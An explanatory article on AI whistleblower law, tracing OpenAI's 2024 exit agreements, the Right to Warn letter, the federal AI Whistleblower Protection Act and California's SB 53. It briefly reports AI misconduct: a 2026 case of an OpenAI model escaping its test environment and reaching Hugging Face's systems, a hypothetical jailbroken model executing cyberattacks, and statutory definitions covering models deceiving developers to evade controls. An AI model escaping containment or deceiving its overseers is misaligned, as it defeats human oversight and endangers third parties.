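# The AI Whistleblower Protection Act and legal protection for AI company employees

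## How OpenAI's exit agreements led to a federal bill and a California law

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is a US Senate bill that would forbid employers to punish people for reporting dangers from artificial intelligence (AI), breaches of federal law connected with it, or security lapses that could let outsiders steal it. Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, and Congress has not passed it. A narrower California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), has protected some employees of the largest AI developers since January 2026. Much of the support for such rules grew out of a dispute in May 2024 over the contracts that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asked departing staff to sign.

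### What whistleblower law does

A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing or danger at an organisation they work or worked for. Whistleblower law limits what the employer may do in response. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI, takes as its core case an employee who is fired for telling the authorities that the employer is breaking the law. If the dismissal stands, colleagues who notice another offence will probably keep quiet. Whistleblower statutes therefore typically allow the employee to sue, or to complain to a government agency, and to win money or the job back.

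Retaliation means any punishment by an employer for a report, such as dismissal, demotion, threats or blacklisting. A protected disclosure is a report for which the law bars retaliation. Whether a report qualifies depends on its content, who makes it and who receives it. For example, a warning may be protected if an employee sends it to a regulator but not if they send it to a newspaper.

Contracts can undo much of this. A nondisclosure agreement forbids a person to reveal confidential information, but an engineer who has signed only that may still call a former employer reckless in an interview, as long as no secrets come out. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even when it is based on public facts. American courts usually hold adults to the contracts they sign. Judges sometimes refuse to enforce a nondisclosure agreement against a genuine whistleblower, as LawAI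 notes, but nobody can count on that, and the prospect of a lawsuit deters many people.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's exit agreement contained both kinds of promise, and departing employees had to sign it or risk losing vested equity. Staff at AI companies receive a large part of their pay as equity, a stake in the company that "vests", or becomes theirs, as they put in time. The agreement's terms lasted for life and barred signatories from even mentioning that it existed. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case history by AIWI, a non-profit that advises AI company employees, OpenAI appears to have followed this practice since 2017. The secrecy clause helps explain why outsiders didn't hear about it for seven years.

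Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. He had spent two years on the company's governance and safety teams, mostly on forecasting, and resigned in April 2024 because he thought it was neglecting safety in its hurry to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in all areas. On 11 May he confirmed his refusal in a comment on the web forum LessWrong. He expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Press estimates of the equity's value ranged from $1.7 million to $2 million. "Basically I wanted to retain my ability to criticize the company," he wrote, adding that he was not yet sure what he would want to say. He was still not wholly free to speak, because he owed OpenAI the confidentiality he had promised when he joined.

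The journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms of the agreements in Vox on 17 May. By Piper's account, OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He also said that he had not known of the provision and should have. Days later Vox obtained company documents. Gizmodo reported that these carried the signatures of Altman and other senior executives and threatened former employees with the loss of their equity. The signatures do not prove that the executives read every clause, but they do show that the threat was part of OpenAI's formal documents.

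OpenAI then wrote to current and former staff that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former employees from existing ones, unless the obligation was mutual. In *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong page that tracks who is free to speak, one former employee says they received the release but felt unable to mention it, because the duty to keep the agreement's existence secret still seemed to apply. The employee asked the company for permission and received it. AIWI counts five people who have publicly confirmed their release, compared with an estimate of more than 500 who may have signed.

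In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, acknowledged that Anthropic's standard severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement terms. He said the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, Ramana Kumar and ten others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI, and the other two of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

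Their argument starts from who holds the information. AI companies know a great deal about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work, have only weak duties to share this with governments, and have a financial motive to avoid scrutiny. Until governments supervise the companies effectively, the signatories wrote, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. Confidentiality agreements stop those employees from speaking to anyone except the company itself. Ordinary whistleblower law does not help, since it covers illegal acts and many of the risks in question "are not yet regulated". The signatories asked AI companies for four commitments:

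1. to make and enforce no agreement that bars criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity;
2. to set up a verifiably anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation;
3. to let staff, past and present, raise concerns with the same bodies and with the public, provided that they protect trade secrets;
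4. not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signatories qualified their last and boldest request. They accepted that employees should use an adequate anonymous channel first, once one exists, but argued that employees should stay free to go to the public until then.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out on the day the letter was published that its signatories called the company reckless without offering many details. Kokotajlo gave two answers on the podcast Hard Fork: his confidentiality agreement made details "tricky", and public information was enough to see the danger. But if the second answer is right, silencing insiders is a smaller loss than the letter suggests. The episode does establish that OpenAI restrained insiders from speaking, since the contracts were real and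 the company withdrew them, but it is much weaker evidence for any specific hazard inside OpenAI.

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had earlier represented the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, offered Kokotajlo free legal help after the Vox report. By mid-June he represented fifteen former OpenAI employees. Lessig told Gazetteer SF that Kokotajlo was already free to talk. He argued that California law treats vested options as wages, and that an employer cannot require a new promise of silence before paying wages already earned. That argument covers the equity and the exit agreement but not the confidentiality terms that employees accept on their first day, and Lessig conceded that his clients still worried about liability. He was therefore considering every way to secure their freedom to speak, "including legislation, or litigation".

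Lessig argued for legislation because he did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves. He compared a right to warn to fire alarms in schools. In Bloomberg Tax's *AI Workers Seek Whistleblower Cover to Expose Emerging Threats* (2024), he said "We need regulation," spoke of a hundred ways companies could lose control of the technology, and called it naïve to expect them to police themselves.

In July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. According to the National Law Review, they alleged that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made them waive the rewards Congress offers whistleblowers. The SEC has not said publicly whether it acted. Five senators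 also wrote to Altman in July.

Grassley, a longtime champion of whistleblower laws, also wrote to Altman in August. He feared that the agreements were "stifling your employees from making protected disclosures to government regulators", and he asked what the company had changed, whether the SEC was investigating, and how many employees had sought permission to speak to federal authorities. An OpenAI spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, later told Bloomberg Tax that the company had voided the non-disparagement terms in May and that its policy protected reports to any government agency. OpenAI published that policy in October 2024.

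### The gap in existing law

The signatories had described the law mostly correctly. The most important statute for them was section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, because most frontier AI companies are headquartered in the state. It protects public and private employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law or regulation to a government agency or inside the company, and it bars employers from adopting policies against such reports.

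Section 1102.5 protects employees only when they report a violation of a law or regulation. LawAI gives an example in which safety testers find that a new model, with a little "jailbreaking" (prompting that gets around its safeguards), gives highly effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and a tester warns the government. If the release didn't violate any law or regulation, the company may fire the tester for the warning.

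Federal law protects government staff and workers in certain industries who give warnings of this kind, but Congress has passed no such protection for employees of AI companies. The similarly named but older Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that the act applies only to government employees. An analyst working on safety at OpenAI therefore lacks the protection that the signatories wanted, though someone doing the same work at a federal agency has it.

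Private-sector workers must instead find a federal statute that covers what they are reporting. Congress has protected workers who report problems in railways and food processing, and those who report tax evasion, money laundering, foreign bribery or health-care fraud. Some of these statutes cover more than lawbreaking. LawAI notes that railway workers are protected when they report hazardous conditions. Haugen used the securities laws by arguing that Facebook had misled its investors. An AI researcher could try the same, but would have to present a safety problem as a financial one. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that a potential whistleblower has to guess whether "this is enough of a financial issue" for the SEC's rules to apply, and that few people want to stake a career on that guess.

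Other states add a little protection. LawAI cites Illinois, whose statute covers any employee who in good faith reports a substantial and specific danger, and Sayidali and colleagues cite New York as a state that protects more than reports of lawbreaking. Judges in many states also forbid firings that violate a clear public policy, but employees can rarely predict how a court will rule.

Bullock and Arnold (2025) stress in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that OpenAI gave up particular clauses, but the law that had permitted them did not change. Any other developer could still propose the same terms to its staff.

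### The federal bill

Grassley's bill addresses both complaints. It would protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if no one has broken a law, and it would void any contract in which an employee signs those rights away. The official record of U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S. 1792, lists five other sponsors: Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz, and Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley. Two Californians, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, introduced the companion bill, H.R. 3460, in the House of Representatives.

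The sponsors had different reasons for supporting the bill. According to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025), Coons had long worried that technology companies know far more about the harms of their products than regulators or the public do. Obernolte presented the bill as a national security measure. Grassley reconciled it with his belief in free enterprise in remarks that the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley published in June 2025. He said that government is "legitimately a referee" in the market, and that the bill would preserve companies' confidentiality while letting people who see wrongdoing speak without punishment.

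Obernolte was willing to write a federal AI rule even though he also led the push for a 2025 proposal for preemption, under which federal law would displace state AI laws. Bullock and Arnold attribute the bill's appeal to how little it demands, since a company complies simply by not retaliating and doesn't have to file reports or delay products.

The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, which handles employment law. Later in 2025, 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support the bill. Senator Chuck Grassley's office published the list of groups, which includes the National Whistleblower Center, the Government Accountability Project, the Center for Democracy & Technology, and the National Consumers League. The groups argued that insiders had often warned about conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal".

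The bill has not come to a vote. In June 2025, Bullock and Arnold thought it was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen, and noted that industry had hardly objected. But more than a year later, *The Future of AI Regulation*, Smulison's article for the National Whistleblower Center, still listed both versions as pending.

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered a nearly identical version of their bill as an amendment (Senate amendment 6115) to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, which Congress treats as one it must pass. Sayidali and colleagues judged this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. The amendment can become law only if it is in the final text that both chambers agree on. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) records that by 15 October 2026 the full House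 had passed its version of the defense bill, while in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had approved one. No vote on the amendment was known as of early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and unpassed bills lapse with it. If the amendment fails, the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bill.

### California's SB 53

California's law originated separately, in SB 1047, a broad safety bill for frontier models, the largest and most powerful AI systems. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in 2024. The bill included protection for employees who speak out. The technology industry and prominent Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, said it would make the state lose its lead in AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 as too stringent.

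Newsom then convened experts to advise on frontier models, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the successor bill. The experts emphasised whistleblowers and recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. Wiener's new bill, SB 53, kept the whistleblower rules and met far less resistance. Bullock and Arnold report that two innovation-minded commentators, the venture capitalist Martin Casado and the policy writer Dean Ball, reacted favourably to it. The state Senate approved an earlier version by 37 votes to none. Newsom signed the final version on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

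SB 53's easier passage came with weaker protections. While the bill was still before the legislature, LawAI thought its drafters had plainly aimed to minimise controversy rather than to give the strongest protection. The final text falls well short of the experts' advice. It covers only employees whose work concerns critical safety incidents, and it mainly protects warnings of catastrophe. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says the law "partially" achieves each aim of a good whistleblower statute. San Francisco Public Press was harsher, titling its article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

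## Who is protected and which dangers they may report

The federal bill would protect almost anyone an employer pays or has paid for work. SB 53 also protects warnings about dangers that break no law, but only when they come from a limited group of employees. It is not yet clear exactly who belongs to that group.

### Employees, contractors and outsiders

S. 1792, in the text published by the U.S. Congress, would protect "covered individuals", who include current and former employees and independent contractors in any job. An employer is any person or organisation engaged in commerce that pays a covered individual for work. The employer does not have to develop AI or be a certain size, so the bill would apply to a hospital that uses diagnostic software as well as to OpenAI.

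SB 53's whistleblower rules bind only frontier developers, which have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026 LawAI could identify just two from public information, OpenAI and xAI. Within such a company, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects the covered employee, meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The law lists four kinds of incident:

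- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death, injury or property loss;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that kills or injures someone;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

| Person | Federal bill | SB 53, for warnings of danger |
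|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator on the staff | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer on another team | Yes | Depends on their duties |
| Contractor | Yes | No, unless a court treats them as an employee |
| Former employee | Yes | Unclear if they first report after leaving |
| Unpaid outside tester | No | No |

Whether SB 53 covers an engineer depends on the meaning of "responsible". LawAI describes a broad reading that includes anyone who works on information security, because the theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident. A narrow reading includes only the safety team, or only those members who deal with catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks the law probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but that the courts may have to decide. An engineer who maintains the billing system would probably not be covered under either reading.

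AI companies often hire contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), so SB 53 leaves out some of the people most likely to notice a danger. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that they are really an employee. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's note to employers, gives this argument some support. It points to California's broad definition of "employee" and advises AI developers to make sure their contractors follow the new rules too. Still, a contractor would have to risk the job before finding out whether a court would accept the argument.

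Unpaid testers have no protection under either measure. The federal bill's list of covered individuals is open-ended, but its definition of employer requires payment. Sayidali and colleagues count this among the bill's three main gaps. Outside researchers depend on access that the AI company controls, and the company can use its terms of service to suspend the account of someone who finds a problem. The SEC's whistleblower programme, by contrast, has rewarded outsiders for years. Paid staff of an outside testing firm would be only a little better off under the federal bill. The firm could not fire them for a report, but an AI developer could apparently stop hiring the firm, because it pays the firm and not the individual.

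### What the federal bill lets people report

The bill covers "AI security vulnerabilities", which are security lapses, and "AI violations", which are violations of federal law or failures to deal with danger.

An AI security vulnerability is any security lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire "emerging" AI technology by theft or other means. Emerging technology is roughly technology that is state of the art at the time of the lapse. An engineer who finds the weights of the company's best model on a badly protected server could report it before anyone steals them. A lapse that exposed only a three-year-old model probably wouldn't qualify.

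An AI violation can be any breach of federal law or regulation connected with the development, deployment or use of AI. The law does not have to be specific to AI, so a bank employee could report lending software that illegally discriminates by race. Breaches of state laws such as SB 53 are not covered.

The bill gives five alternative definitions of artificial intelligence. One covers any set of techniques, "including machine learning", designed to approximate a cognitive task. The bill's separate definition of "artificial system" excludes common commercial products with AI inside them, such as word processors and map navigation. The definition about techniques does not use that term, so it is unclear whether the exclusion applies there.

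An AI violation can also be an employer's failure to "appropriately respond" when AI poses a substantial and specific danger to national security or to public health or safety. The whistleblower must reasonably believe both that the danger exists and that the employer has handled it badly. The bill doesn't define "substantial", "specific" or "appropriately". Ben Gantt, a Harvard Law School student, gives the example of an employee who learns that a chatbot creates emotional attachments and contributes to psychotic episodes. Gantt considers this a substantial and specific danger to public health, though it would probably not meet SB 53's test.

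Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, wants the bill to also cover reports that a company has ignored its own safety protocols. Her example is OpenAI's rushed testing of its model GPT-4 Omni in 2024. Under the current text, an employee who reported such a shortcut would have to connect it to a security lapse, a breach of federal law or a substantial and specific danger.

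### SB 53's two grounds

A covered employee in California may report that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. They may also report that the developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules. California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107* defines catastrophic risk, and a danger must meet all of these conditions:

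- The risk is foreseeable and material.
- The developer's work on a model, or its use or release of one, would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.
- The harm would come from a single incident.
- In that incident the model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or commit a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight.

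The definition excludes information already available elsewhere in similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage. The section refers to foundation models, meaning general-purpose models trained on broad data, and not only to frontier models, so a covered employee may also warn about a frontier developer's smaller systems.

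LawAI objects that few employees could calculate whether a new and uncertain risk reaches these figures, and fears that many will stay silent. Taken literally, the definition excludes a risk of 49 deaths. It could also exclude a model that might kill hundreds of people in separate incidents, because no single incident would kill enough of them.

Neither measure requires the whistleblower to be right. The federal bill protects a person who "reasonably believes" that the conduct qualifies, and SB 53 protects one who has "reasonable cause to believe" it does. An evaluator who misreads an ambiguous test keeps protection if the mistake was reasonable. Sincerity alone is not enough, although Luskin describes the federal bill as requiring only good faith. SB 53 requires only good faith to use the anonymous internal channel that the largest developers must provide. LawAI points out that an employee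 could therefore properly use the channel on a sincere hunch, but have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished them.

### A model that can carry out cyberattacks

Bullock and Arnold describe a company whose newest model beats its competitors. A routine safety evaluation finds that, after a little jailbreaking, the model will plan and execute cyberattacks. The evaluators believe these attacks could cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. The company adds safeguards that its employees think are easy to get around, and publicly misrepresents the test results. An evaluator then reports the true results to a government agency.

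The federal bill would probably protect the evaluator. The danger is specific because the tests showed what a particular model can do, and damage on that scale is substantial. The weak safeguards are evidence of an inadequate response. The evaluator wouldn't have to show that releasing the model was illegal, and a contractor who ran the same tests would have the same protection.

Under SB 53 the danger itself is probably not reportable. Tens of millions of dollars is less than a tenth of the required $1 billion, and the evaluator can't add up the damage from separate attacks. An attack on infrastructure might kill more than 50 people, for example by cutting power to hospitals, but the evaluator would need reasonable cause to believe that. Even then, the attack may not count, because the model attacks only after a person has jailbroken it and given it a target, and LawAI reads the law as excluding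 any cyberattack that a human directs, however large. That reading may be too strict for an attack that a person starts and then leaves the model to run, since the definition depends on oversight, not on who began the attack.

The evaluator has a better chance of protection when reporting false public statements by the company. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, or about how they manage it. If the company announced that its tests for catastrophic cyber risk had found nothing of concern, the evaluator could probably report that as a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, even though the danger falls below the threshold. If the company had said only that the model was "safe for business", the statement would be much harder to connect to catastrophic risk. The ban exempts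 statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, but a company that knew its test results could hardly rely on that exemption.

### Breaches that any employee may report

SB 53 created several legal duties besides the ban on false statements. Frontier developers must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish and follow a safety framework, and they must not misstate their compliance with it.

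A company that violates any of these duties breaks state law, so any employee may report it under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. Section 1107.1 (reproduced on FindLaw) expressly preserves that right for employees outside SB 53's definition. The billing engineer may have no protection for warning that the model is dangerous, but can report the company for lying about catastrophic risks.

In this respect, California already provides some of what Luskin wants from Congress. If a large developer's framework promises certain tests before release and the company skips them, any employee may report it. Contractors are not protected in this way, because section 1102.5 covers only employees. The duty to report incidents also does little to prevent them. LawAI notes that an employee may report an incident the company has concealed, but SB 53 creates no matching protection for warning that one is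 likely.

### The dispute over SB 53's scope

San Francisco Public Press argued that amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 gutted the whistleblower rules. Legislative analyses of earlier versions largely support the claim that the law became narrower. The March text is from the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), and the July text is from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

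| | March 2025 | July 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| People protected | Any employee | Employees and contractors, with a ban on gag clauses for outside risk assessors | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Cyberattacks | Any | Any that the model conducts or assists | Only those without meaningful human oversight |
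| Harm that counts together | No limit stated | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |

A California Legislature analysis of the 2 September version still mentioned contractors. Nine days later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed their removal among changes made "to address opposition concerns". One change instead broadened protection by lowering the threshold for deaths and injuries from 100 to 50. The July wording would have been clearly better for the evaluator in the cyberattack example because it covered attacks in which a model merely assists. It also allowed the damage from a series of attacks to count together, although the total would still have had to exceed $1 billion.

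Covered employees may report a danger resulting from a "foreseeable and material risk", even if no harm has occurred yet. Wiener was therefore right to tell San Francisco Public Press that the protection applied "before or after" harm. The newspaper overstated the restriction when it reported that employees could generally speak up only after harm had occurred. Its reason was that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm, but that list determines which employees the law covers, not what they may report. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy still had a reasonable practical complaint, that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to know that a risk was large enough. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* predicted that the law's many qualifications would make lawsuits long and expensive.

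Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a co-sponsor of the bill, defended a narrow law. He said that protecting more people would lead more of them to use the law unfairly against companies, and that the developers' worries about trade secrets deserved to be taken seriously. LawAI adds that employees who handle safety incidents are well placed to judge risks, so their reports should be better informed.

In a letter that California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reproduces, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed any danger standard. They argued that existing law sets a clear boundary by protecting reports of illegal acts, while "specific and substantial danger" is inherently subjective, especially in research, where experts disagree about what is risky.

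The business groups are right that illegality is easier to judge. But protecting only reports of lawbreaking would leave a tester unprotected whenever no law yet covers a new hazard, the problem that prompted these measures. Gandhi's concern about secrets is a better reason to restrict who may receive a report than who may make one, because a contractor who reports to the state's Attorney General gives nothing to a competitor.

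### Speculative dangers

Critics also worry about the federal bill's threshold, that a danger be "substantial and specific". Bullock and Arnold, who support the bill, think this will probably exclude "highly speculative future harms". In response to a different worry, that the phrase requires a disaster, Sayidali and colleagues say that federal law has used it for decades and that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. Both points can be true, because the threshold can cover a moderate danger that is well documented and still exclude an enormous one that is vague.

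In a 2026 case that Sayidali and colleagues describe, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation by exploiting an unknown software flaw. It reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had warned beforehand that this model could escape from this environment would have had a specific danger to report, but one who warned only that AI agents will someday escape human control probably would not.

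The limit excludes some of what worried the signatories of the Right to Warn letter, who feared human extinction from systems that nobody had yet built. Bullock and Arnold accept a limit because a very broad law might let disgruntled employees take secrets without being punished. But employees may have to wait until test results support a general fear, and because the technology is moving fast, that may leave little time to act.

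### New York's broader standard

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, already uses the phrase "substantial and specific danger" for private employers in every industry. It protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who are not themselves employers, whether or not the problem falls within their job duties. They need only reasonably believe that a practice breaks the law or poses such a danger to public health or safety. The earlier wording, reproduced in Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Old Labor Law Section 740*, required both a violation and a danger, except in cases of health care fraud.

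In New York, the evaluator, the billing engineer and the contractor could probably all report the cyberattack model. They would normally have to tell a supervisor first and allow time to correct the problem before going to the authorities. The statute waives this requirement if they reasonably believe that the supervisor already knows and won't act, as in Bullock and Arnold's example. It doesn't protect unpaid testers, because it covers people who work for "wages or other remuneration".

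In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices that could put New Yorkers at risk. According to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), any worker with relevant inside knowledge could respond, reports could be anonymous, and the appeal named no company. The appeal did not change who has legal protection. An unpaid tester may send in a report but gains no claim under section 740, and an engineer employed in San Francisco probably can't rely on New York's employment law.

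New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large AI developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents quickly. Workers covered by section 740 will then be able to report breaches of those duties as violations of law. In November James announced a unit that will enforce the new rules (*New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats*, 2026).

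## Who may be told, and how trade secrets are guarded

A covered employee who knows of a reportable danger can still lose protection by telling the wrong person. Both measures protect reports to the government and to certain people inside the company, but not reports to a journalist, an outside safety organisation or the public.

### The permitted recipients

| Recipient | Federal bill | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
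| Supervisor | Yes | Yes |
| Colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem | Yes | Only if the colleague is also a covered employee |
| Federal regulator or law enforcement agency | Yes | Yes |
| Member of Congress | Yes | Unclear, because "federal authority" has no definition |
| California's Attorney General | Probably, as a law enforcement agency | Yes |
| Outside safety organisation | No | No |
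| Journalist or the public | No | No |

The federal bill would also protect people who start, testify in or help with an investigation by Congress, the Justice Department or an appropriate agency.

The two measures differ most on which colleagues an employee may tell. Under the federal bill, the employee needs only a reasonable belief that the colleague has authority to deal with the problem. SB 53, as the California Legislature passed it, requires that the colleague actually have that authority and also be a covered employee. An engineer who warns the company's chief lawyer would satisfy the federal bill, but under SB 53 might have to show that the lawyer's job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents.

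SB 53 also leaves California's Office of Emergency Services off its list of protected recipients, even though it requires the office to set up a way for members of the public to report critical safety incidents. An employee who reports an incident there would have to rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects reports of lawbreaking to any government agency. Covered employees would be safer reporting to the Attorney General, whose whistleblower hotline they may use.

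Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. Under section 1107.1, which FindLaw reproduces, the company must update the whistleblower every month on its investigation and share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses a director, the company does not have to share it with that director.

The Right to Warn letter called for employees to be free to raise concerns with regulators, the company's board, an independent expert organisation and the public. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act and SB 53 both protect reports to regulators, and SB 53's internal channel takes warnings to the board, though they may arrive three months late. Neither measure protects employees who warn an independent expert organisation or the public.

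This also limits the federal bill's effect on contracts. The bill voids an agreement only if it waives "the rights and remedies provided for in this section". Because the bill gives nobody a right to speak to the public, a company could apparently still ask departing staff to promise never to criticise it in interviews. Kokotajlo refused to promise this in 2024. If OpenAI brought the clause back, the bill would let its former employees speak to a senator but not to a reporter.

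### Testimony to a city council

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He then agreed to testify on 5 October to the New York City Council rather than Congress. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, had asked him to appear and had urged AI whistleblowers to testify. The council was considering several AI bills, including one that would pay whistleblowers part of any fines resulting from their reports. WGAU's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) lists Coxon among those who spoke.

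Neither the federal bill nor SB 53 appears to cover testimony to a city council. A council is not part of Congress or a federal authority, and because it makes laws, it is hard to describe as a "regulatory or law enforcement agency". New York's section 740 does include testimony to elected local bodies, but it protects only people whom New York's employment law covers.

The federal bill covers disclosures to a congressional committee, but it might not have protected Coxon if he had told one the same things. He warned that AI could become too powerful for people to control, and a court might find that too general to be a "specific" danger.

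### The case for secrecy

AI companies have a serious reason to want the law to protect disclosures to only a few recipients. Much of a developer's value lies in knowledge that fits into a few pages, such as how it designed a model or which training methods worked. The law protects a trade secret only while it stays secret, and a court can award damages after a leak but can't restore the secrecy. Under the very broad kind of law that Bullock and Arnold warn against, a disgruntled employee could give secrets to a competitor and claim the leak was a safety warning.

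Safety findings are also hard to separate from secrets. A researcher who wants to explain why nobody can properly monitor a model may have to describe how the model works, and that description could help a competitor as well as inform a regulator. On 1 September 2026 The Information published an article about a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. The article dealt with concerns about whether OpenAI could monitor the model, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

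National security is another concern. The federal bill includes weak protection of state-of-the-art AI among the dangers employees may report, and a law that encouraged them to send technical files to outsiders would make theft easier. Companies have some reason to fear their own staff. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) mentions the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met.

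Little industry opposition to the federal bill is on record, though Bullock and Arnold warned in June 2025 that critics might come forward. The California business groups that opposed a danger standard in SB 53 mainly argued that it was subjective. Supporters of whistleblower laws, including Bullock, Arnold, and Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, have given some of the clearest statements of the trade-secret argument.

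### How far the two measures protect secrets

Bullock and Arnold think the federal bill handles the problem sensibly, because it protects reports of danger only when they go to suitable officials or to people inside the company. Regulators don't build competing models, so reporting to them doesn't give trade secrets to a competitor. An employee who sent the same information to a rival or a newspaper would have no protection.

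Courts have read similar lists of recipients literally. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report fraud at public companies, names much the same recipients as the federal bill. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), two auditors who lost their jobs after speaking to a Seattle newspaper argued that press reports can bring information to Congress. The federal appeals court that covers California ruled against them because the statute does not list the press.

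SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's Public Records Act, so a competitor can't obtain one by filing a request. The Attorney General may pass a report to the governor, the legislature, state agencies or the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027 the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of these reports that leaves out trade secrets and anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality.

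The exemption wouldn't cover a complaint under section 1102.5 by the billing engineer from the earlier example, so the state would need another legal ground to withhold it. The federal bill has no confidentiality rule. Federal agencies can withhold trade secrets under the Freedom of Information Act, but that act doesn't apply to Congress, and the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in debate, even if they reveal a company's secrets. Congress is therefore the riskiest recipient on the bill's list for a company.

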